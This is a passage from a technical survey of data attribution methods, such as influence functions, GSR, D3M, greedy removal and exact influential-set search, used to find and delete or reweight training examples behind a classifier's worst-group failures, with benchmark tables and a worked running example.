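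Influence functions suit this task unusually well. Only the last layer is trained, with a penalty on large parameters, so the loss is strictly convex and the derivative is exact at the minimum. GSR also changes the example weights gradually, refitting the layer and recalculating the scores each time. It therefore avoids extrapolating to full deletion, where masking causes the largest errors.

Qiao and colleagues compared GSR with a version that leaves out the inverse Hessian and uses only the dot product of the gradients. This is one of the few direct comparisons of attribution methods on worst-group accuracy, given here in per cent. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not, grouped by the identities they mention.

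| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| GSR without the Hessian | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 |

Including the inverse Hessian raised worst-group accuracy by 0.7 to 5.4 points, but the scores achieved most of the improvement over standard training without it. GSR beat DFR, which uses the same amount of group information, by an average of one point. Unlike D3M's reported results, GSR's came with a drop in mean accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.9% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 85.9% on CivilComments.

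A smaller experiment compared versions of the Hessian when retraining a whole network. The network had about 5,000 parameters and sorted coloured handwritten digits into two classes, with colour as the spurious feature. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%.

| Scores | Whole network | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function without approximating the Hessian | 94.1% | 91.2% |
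| Influence function with a rough approximation | 80.2% | Not tested |
| Gradient dot product | 91.9% | 91.1% |

A poor approximation of the Hessian did almost 14 points worse than leaving it out, and slightly worse than standard training. The paper doesn't report variation across random seeds for this experiment, but the size of the difference suggests that an engineer cannot assume a more elaborate score is better. Accurate calculation is also slow. For the 50-layer network on Waterbirds, Qiao and colleagues estimate that one round of scoring would take 18 hours without approximating the Hessian and 3.6 hours with the rough approximation. Last-layer GSR completed 100 rounds in under five minutes.

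GSR's learned weights do more than balance the groups. GSR gave more weight to minority groups overall, but the best models did not weight all groups equally, and weights varied widely within each group. On Waterbirds, the five highest-weighted examples were all from minority groups, and the five lowest-weighted were all from majority groups.

Qiao and colleagues then replaced up to 40% of the held-out class labels with wrong ones but kept the target labels correct. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. These errors would have been hard to separate from useful minority examples by filtering on loss. GSR could separate them because it used the clean target set to estimate which examples help each group.

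### Pruning hard examples with the spurious feature

Mulchandani and Kim also repair models by deleting examples, but they rank the examples by difficulty instead of by attribution score. They define difficulty as the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label early in training. Their results indicate which examples a good attribution score should identify.

Their explanation for why a few examples matter is that relying on a spurious feature reduces the training loss very little when the network can already classify an image by its core feature, but much more when the core feature is hard to recognise. The course of training in their CIFAR-10 experiment is consistent with this. When the line was in easy images, the network relied on it during the first epochs but stopped as training continued, whereas when the line was in hard images, the reliance persisted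 or grew.

They found the same pattern in text. They removed all MultiNLI examples with negation words, then added the word "never" to the end of 100 of the 57,498 contradiction examples. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% with no added words, 55.2% when they added "never" to the 100 easiest examples, and 1.0% when they added it to the 100 hardest.

These experiments added the spurious feature to chosen examples. A third experiment used CelebA, where the feature occurred naturally, and deleted examples instead. The network had to tell men from women, and in the training set half of the men wore glasses but none of the women did. The network often misclassified women with glasses. Deleting the hardest 10% of the men with glasses considerably improved accuracy on these women, while deleting the easiest 97% did not improve it.

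The number of majority examples alone cannot explain this result, because the much larger deletion was the one that failed. In the running example, deletion cannot fix the failure on a group that has no training examples. The CelebA data differs because the men without glasses give the network other evidence about the class.

Mulchandani and Kim chose which examples to prune based on the strength of the spurious feature. If the feature is weak, examples that contain it are as likely to be hard as any others, so deleting the hardest examples in each class removes enough of them to help. If the feature is strong, it makes majority examples easy, so the hardest examples are mostly minority examples, and deleting them would worsen the failure. For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, they therefore used group labels and deleted only the hardest majority examples.

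Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI, but the deletions were far larger than in the experiments with 100 examples. The researchers tested pruning rates of 25% to 75% on Waterbirds, where they also equalised the two classes, and 20% to 33% on MultiNLI. Deleting easy examples with the spurious feature did not help on MultiNLI, so the choice of examples mattered there as well. However, the benchmark results do not show that a handful of examples caused the original failures.

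None of these experiments tested whether TRAK or influence functions give the hard majority examples the most harmful scores. D3M's selection on CelebA-Age may overlap with those examples, since young people with grey hair are probably hard to classify by age. Researchers could test this by ranking the same examples by attribution score and by difficulty, deleting the same number under each ranking, and comparing worst-group accuracy.

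### How accurate the scores have to be

D3M chooses which examples to delete using only the signs of its combined scores, or their order if the engineer sets the number to delete. Jain and colleagues report accuracy after retraining but do not compare the predicted change in each group's log-odds with the actual change. Their results therefore show that the ranking was useful, but not that the effect sizes were right.

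The number of deletions is an indirect check on the sizes of the estimated effects. If effects were additive and the group weights stayed fixed, it would be best to delete exactly the examples with negative scores. On CelebA-Age, this rule deleted slightly too many examples. With hand-labelled groups on ImageNet, it deleted too many to be usable, so the researchers chose the number using validation data instead. They attribute that excess to calculating the group weights from only one class.

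The rule fails in the running example. The minority group has a much higher loss and gets 92% of the weight, so all 95 majority examples have negative scores. Deleting them all leaves worst-group accuracy at zero. If the engineer deletes only majority examples, worst-group accuracy is 100% after 89 or 90 deletions and zero after any other number. The engineer cannot tell from the original scores where to stop.

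Recalculating the scores solves this problem. If the engineer deletes one example with the most negative score, refits the model and repeats, the majority examples keep negative scores until 90 of them are gone. All ten remaining examples then have positive scores and the procedure stops. GSR's repeated refitting has a similar advantage over scoring the data once.

On CelebA-Age, deleting D3M's selection improved worst-group accuracy, but so did a much larger random deletion from the majority, so a successful repair does not show that the method found the most influential set. The improvement is causal evidence about D3M's selection as a whole, because the new network was trained from scratch without those examples, but it does not show which of the deleted examples were necessary.

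GSR provides even less evidence about the cause of the original failure, because the examples it reweights were not in the failing network's training data. In one test, Qiao and colleagues removed every minority example from the first stage of training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell to 32.6% with standard training, but GSR raised it to 87.8% by retraining the last layer on held-out examples. The influence scores correctly guided that retraining, but the original problem was that the first stage had no minority examples.

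Methods that do not estimate influence can also produce large gains in worst-group accuracy. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify likely minority examples as those whose features lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. They then learn a transformation of the features that suppresses the differences between majority and minority examples, and retrain the classifier. The method uses no group labels, and it improved worst-group accuracy by 20% on average over standard training. A rise in worst-group accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that attribution scores are accurate.

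Detecting minority examples can improve worst-group accuracy even when the detection is inaccurate. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags likely minority examples by a network's sensitivity to perturbations, then gives them more weight. On Waterbirds, it flagged about twice as many examples as there were in the minority groups, but worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Accuracy on the majority groups fell by only one or two points. This result is preliminary and comes from one dataset and one random seed.

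Missing minority examples may do more harm than flagging too many. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) found that JTT placed many minority examples in the majority and so gave them too little weight. Applying JTT's reweighting to groups from the paper's more accurate detection method improved worst-group accuracy.

How much mistakes in choosing examples harm a repair also depends on whether the repair adds weight or deletes examples. In the running example, suppose an engineer balances the groups by counting each of the five minority examples 19 times. The minority score rises to 0.66, compared with 0.09 after deleting 90 majority examples. If the engineer mistakenly gives five majority examples the same extra weight, the minority score is still 0.62. But if the engineer mistakenly deletes two minority examples along with the 90 majority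 examples, the score is −0.14 and the model still misclassifies the whole minority group.

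## Methods that account for interactions between examples

An engineer can repair the model in the running example with D3M's scores by recalculating them after every deletion, because each deletion changes the effect of the next. Other methods estimate the joint effect of a set of examples with a formula, search directly for the most influential set, or retrain the model after removing sets chosen in advance. Most of these methods take more computation than adding up single-example scores, and all of them can still miss the examples behind a group's failure.

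### Deleting one example at a time and refitting

*Adaptive greedy removal* scores every training example, deletes the one with the largest effect in the desired direction, refits the model and repeats. It is a modern version of the stepwise deletion that Belsley, Kuh and Welsch suggested in 1980. If the target is the minority score in the running example, it deletes majority examples one after another, and their effects grow:

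| Deletion | Residual before deletion | Leverage before deletion | Rise in the minority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.00075 |
| 50th | 0.18 | 0.020 | 0.0029 |
| 70th | 0.29 | 0.032 | 0.0080 |
| 90th | 0.83 | 0.091 | 0.068 |

The 90th deletion has 90 times the effect of the first, although the two examples are identical. Only six majority examples remain by then, so the model fits them worse and each one affects the fit more. Even the influence function captures most of this growth if one recalculates it after each refit. The 90 estimates then add up to 0.63, close to the actual rise of 0.67, whereas a single round of scoring gives 0.07.

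Refitting also helps with cancellation. In the earlier cancellation example, a single round of scoring would select both training examples, although deleting only the second would lower the prediction more than deleting both. Greedy removal starts by deleting the second example. After the refit, deleting the first example as well would raise the prediction by 0.22, so the procedure stops. Hu and colleagues prove that, in data like those of their counterexamples, when this kind of cancellation occurs, greedy removal finds the best set of at most two examples if that set contains the most influential single example.

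Without that condition, the first deletion can be a mistake that the procedure never reverses. For instance, with Hu and colleagues' two clusters of copies, greedy removal starts in the low-leverage cluster even when deleting the other cluster would have a larger effect.

They also compared greedy removal with a single round of scoring on three real datasets, using linear regression for the strength of concrete, logistic regression for waveforms and a small neural network for handwritten digits. Greedy removal had a larger average effect on the target at every set size they tried, and it did better on more of the test examples. For the neural network they averaged over five models, so an exact version would have needed five training runs per deletion, and they used an approximation to reduce the computation.

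Huang and colleagues tested two versions of greedy removal for finding small decisive sets. The version using exact single-deletion effects passed all their tests, including the gene-expression and house-sale data on which the additive methods had failed. The version using influence functions also succeeded on both datasets but failed on the synthetic data with one extreme outlier. When removing only one point, the method has no chance to correct its first score by refitting the model.

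In a third real dataset, with measurements of about 130 saltmarsh sparrows, deleting one bird changes the coefficient for head length from −0.69 to 0.40. Both greedy methods and both additive methods found this bird. Two more elaborate algorithms designed for least squares did not, although one of them, Moitra and Rohatgi's NetApprox, had succeeded on the gene and housing datasets.

Huang and colleagues found no realistic data on which exact greedy removal fails, but Moitra and Rohatgi had constructed an artificial case. In it, a few distant points lie exactly on the line fitted to all the data. Their residuals are zero, so deleting any one of them doesn't change the fit, but after deleting all of them, the remaining points no longer determine a slope. Greedy removal may have similar trouble with a neural network that fits its training data almost perfectly, since nearly every residual is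 tiny at the start.

The method is practical in linear regression, where formulas give the effect of deleting each example after each refit. With 75,000 examples and 50 features, exact greedy removal of up to 1% of the data took Huang and colleagues 76 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for a single round of exact scores and about an hour for NetApprox. Neural networks have no such formulas. An engineer could delete examples in batches to save training runs, but the scores used to choose each batch would ignore interactions between the examples in it.

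### Second-order estimates

With a formula for the joint effect of removing a set of examples, one can search for influential sets without retraining the model for each candidate. In least squares, the exact effect involves the series $I + M + M^2 + \dots$, where the matrix $M$ contains the leverages and cross-leverages of the removed examples. The influence function keeps only the first term, $I$. Basu, You and Feizi proposed a second-order version for sets in 2020, and Hu and colleagues show that in linear regression it keeps the first two terms, $I + M$.

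For the 90 majority examples in the running example, each term of the series is 0.9 times the previous one. The second-order estimate is therefore 1.9 times the influence function's, but the correct factor is 10. It predicts that the minority score will rise by 0.13 instead of 0.67. Reaching 95% of the actual effect would take 29 terms. For identical examples, the second term can at most double the estimate, so it helps least where masking is most severe.

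For squared loss, a Newton step for the whole set includes the entire series. Each candidate set requires solving one equation per parameter. That is two equations in the running example, but millions or more for a neural network unless one adjusts only its last layer.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* corrects for a different omission, the curvature of the target. Write $u_i = \tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ for the influence function's estimate of how the parameters move when one deletes example i. The method estimates the effect of deleting a set S as

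$$\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}u_i \;+\; \frac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j ,$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the target. The first sum is the ordinary influence estimate. In the second, a pair of examples contributes a positive amount if deleting either one moves the parameters in directions that affect the target similarly, at least when the target curves upwards in every direction.

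In logistic regression, a pair's contribution is the product of the two examples' residuals and a measure of how similar their inputs are. For similar inputs, it is positive if the labels match and negative if they differ. When we choose data to add, similar examples therefore count as redundant if they share a label and complementary if they don't. A waterbird and a landbird over the same stretch of water could be complementary, if the similarity measure depends on the background. But a pair's contribution is also small when the model fits either example closely, because that example's residual is small. Saturation can therefore affect this correction as well as the ordinary scores.

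The paper tests the estimates by retraining without sets of similar examples and measuring the change in average test loss. It covers six combinations of dataset and model, with models including logistic regression, small networks and ResNet-9. Ordinary influence estimates ranked the sets well in some cases, but their Spearman correlation with the actual effects was close to zero in the hardest. Adding the pair terms gave the highest correlation in every case and raised it by as much as 0.67. Basu and colleagues' correction was unstable in the same tests.

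These results show that the target's curvature can matter greatly for ranking coherent sets. But the method still uses the influence function to estimate how the parameters move, so it still omits the leverages and cross-leverages. In the running example, if the target is the minority score, the pair terms are all zero because the score is linear in the weights. If the target is the squared loss on a minority example, the pair terms change the estimated effect of deleting 90 majority examples from −0.211 to −0.207, which is slightly further from the actual effect of −1.67.

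The same paper uses the pair terms to choose training data, adding one example at a time and penalising those that resemble earlier choices. On two image datasets, small selections based on ordinary influence scores came from only a few classes and produced worse networks than random selections. The pair terms avoided this. In a larger test, each method chose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The average score on seven benchmarks was 66.9 with the pair terms, 63.0 with random selection and 57.3 with ordinary influence scores. Redundant selections could also leave out minority groups, but the paper reports no group accuracies.

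### Exact search for the most influential set

For one class of problems, it is possible to find the best set of a given size without trying them all. In their 2026 paper, Konrad and Kuschnig do this for a regression with one feature and no constant term. They maximise the ratio given earlier for the fall in the slope, $\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i \,/\, \sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2$, with a method that Dinkelbach published in 1967:

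1. Start with a guess η for how far the slope will fall, such as zero.
2. Give each example the score $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$ and select the k examples with the highest scores.
3. Calculate how far the slope falls without those examples, and use this as the new η.
4. Repeat until the selected set stays the same.

The score equals $x_i(r_i + \eta x_i)$, where $r_i + \eta x_i$ is the residual that the example would have if the slope were lower by $\eta$. The search therefore scores each example using its residual from the line that would remain after the removal, instead of from the line that the set has distorted.

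A regression with six points shows how this differs from greedy removal. Point A has a feature value of 1 and a residual of 3. Two identical points, called B, each have a feature value of 2 and a residual of 1. The other three points each have a feature value of 1 and a residual of −7/3. Removing points has the following effects.

| Points removed | Fall in the slope |
|---|---|
| A | 3/11 = 0.27 |
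| One B | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| A and one B | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Both Bs | 4/4 = 1.00 |

A is the best single point to remove, but the best pair is the two Bs. They account for 8 of the total sum of squares of 12, so removing them leaves little data to determine the slope. Greedy removal deletes A first and ends with a fall of 0.71. The exact search also selects A and one B in its first round, when η is zero. With η at 0.71, A scores 3.71 and each B scores 4.86, so the search switches to the two Bs. Another round selects the same pair.

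The best sets of size k and k + 1 are therefore not always *nested*, meaning the larger need not contain the smaller. Any procedure that only adds examples to its previous choice will miss some of these best sets.

Konrad and Kuschnig compared their search with full enumeration on more than 10,000 small simulated datasets for each design, and it always found the best set. It took less than 0.2 seconds to find a set of 100,000 among a million examples. They then applied it to seven randomised trials of microcredit, where the best set of one size often did not contain the best smaller sets. Greedy removal often came close to the maximum effect even when it chose different households, but in a trial from Mongolia, one early choice kept its effect well below the maximum for all larger sets.

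The guarantee covers a single coefficient, or a prediction proportional to it. If there are other features, the method subtracts their estimated contribution and keeps this adjustment fixed, whereas full retraining would re-estimate it. In the running example, both weights change after a deletion, so the search would not be exact. A group's loss is also not linear in the coefficient, so the method would have to approximate it linearly. No comparable guarantee exists for neural networks.

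### Whether a set is more influential than chance would predict

Every dataset has a most influential set of examples, even if nothing is wrong with it. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) use extreme value theory, which describes the distribution of maxima, to derive how large that set's effect would be in linear regression through ordinary sampling variation. Very large effects can occur by chance if the set stays small as the data grow and the features or residuals have heavy tails. Large effects are much rarer when the tails are light or the set grows slowly with the dataset.

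To test a set, one chooses the type of distribution, divides the rest of the data into blocks, and finds the most influential set in each block. One then estimates the distribution's parameters from the influence of these sets and calculates the probability of an effect as large as the one observed.

The size of an effect alone does not show whether a set of records has excessive influence. Konrad and Kuschnig examined the coefficient for a race category with 378 relevant records in a dataset of 20,800 law school records. Removing 77 records reversed the coefficient's sign, from −0.041 to 0.112, but this change was within the expected variation for the most influential set of that size. Removing 17 records changed it only to −0.022, yet that influence was excessive according to the test (p = 0.019).

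For a failing group, the test can help distinguish a small anomalous cluster from ordinary variation. It cannot rule out a redundant majority as the cause, because the theory assumes that the set is a vanishing share of the data. A significant result does not mean that the examples are wrong, since they might be a rare group that the model has failed to represent. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend investigating the set and analysing it separately, and would consider excluding it if it reflects measurement errors or outliers irrelevant to the question.

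### Attribution to predefined sets

An engineer can also choose the sets before calculating any scores. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into non-overlapping sets and gives each set one score. The target can be any property of the model, including its loss on a group. With ten sets, leave-one-out retraining needs eleven models, however many examples there are, and it directly measures the joint effect of the examples in each set.

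Their faster versions of influence functions, TracIn and TRAK do not capture masking among a set's members, which only retraining without the set can do. They calculate one gradient for the set's summed loss, which equals the sum of its members' gradients. This gave speedups of 10 to 50 times in many of their experiments, but it leaves the influence function's score for the set unchanged.

How useful the scores are also depends on how the sets are formed. When Ley and colleagues drew sets of 64 examples at random, the highest-scoring sets contained roughly equal numbers of examples with positive and negative individual scores. When they clustered the examples by their gradients, the highest-scoring set contained only examples with positive scores. Larger sets can hide useful differences between examples. In a search for mislabeled handwritten digits, TracIn scores for gradient clusters of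 16 did slightly better than individual scores, but clusters of 256 did little better than chance.

Pruning sometimes worked better with scores for sets of examples than with scores for individual ones. Networks trained without the 75% of CIFAR-10 images that TracIn ranked least important reached 74.4% accuracy when it scored images individually and 87.5% when it scored them in sets of 1,024. Ley and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, so the effect on small groups is unknown from this result.

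Masking can also occur between sets. Suppose an engineer divides 90 majority examples in the running example into nine sets of ten. Removing any one set and retraining raises the minority score by 0.008, so each set looks harmless. The nine effects add up to 0.07, but removing all nine sets together raises the score by 0.67. Retraining reveals the cause only if one of the sets tested contains most of the redundant examples.

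### A procedure for a failing group

These methods suggest a way to investigate a group's failure, although no study has tested the whole sequence:

1. **Choose the target.** Use the group's average loss on validation examples, and reserve other examples from every group for the final check.
2. **Form coherent candidate sets.** Base them on a shared label and suspected spurious feature, a common source, or similar features or gradients. Vary their size, and include the number of deletions that would make the groups equal.
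3. **Score each set jointly.** For a linear model or the last layer of a network, calculate a Newton step for the whole set and evaluate every group's loss at the new parameters. For a whole network, use cheaper scores only to decide which sets to try first.
4. **Retrain without the leading sets.** Use several random seeds for a neural network. For comparison, delete the same number of examples at random from the same groups.
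5. **Check every group.** Measure accuracy on the reserved examples, and inspect the deleted examples before discarding them for good.

In the running example, the final check would rule out deleting all 95 majority examples but not deleting 90. The comparison with random deletion would show no difference, since deleting any 90 majority examples has the same effect. That result would point to group imbalance as the cause, and the engineer could collect more minority examples instead of discarding most of the data.
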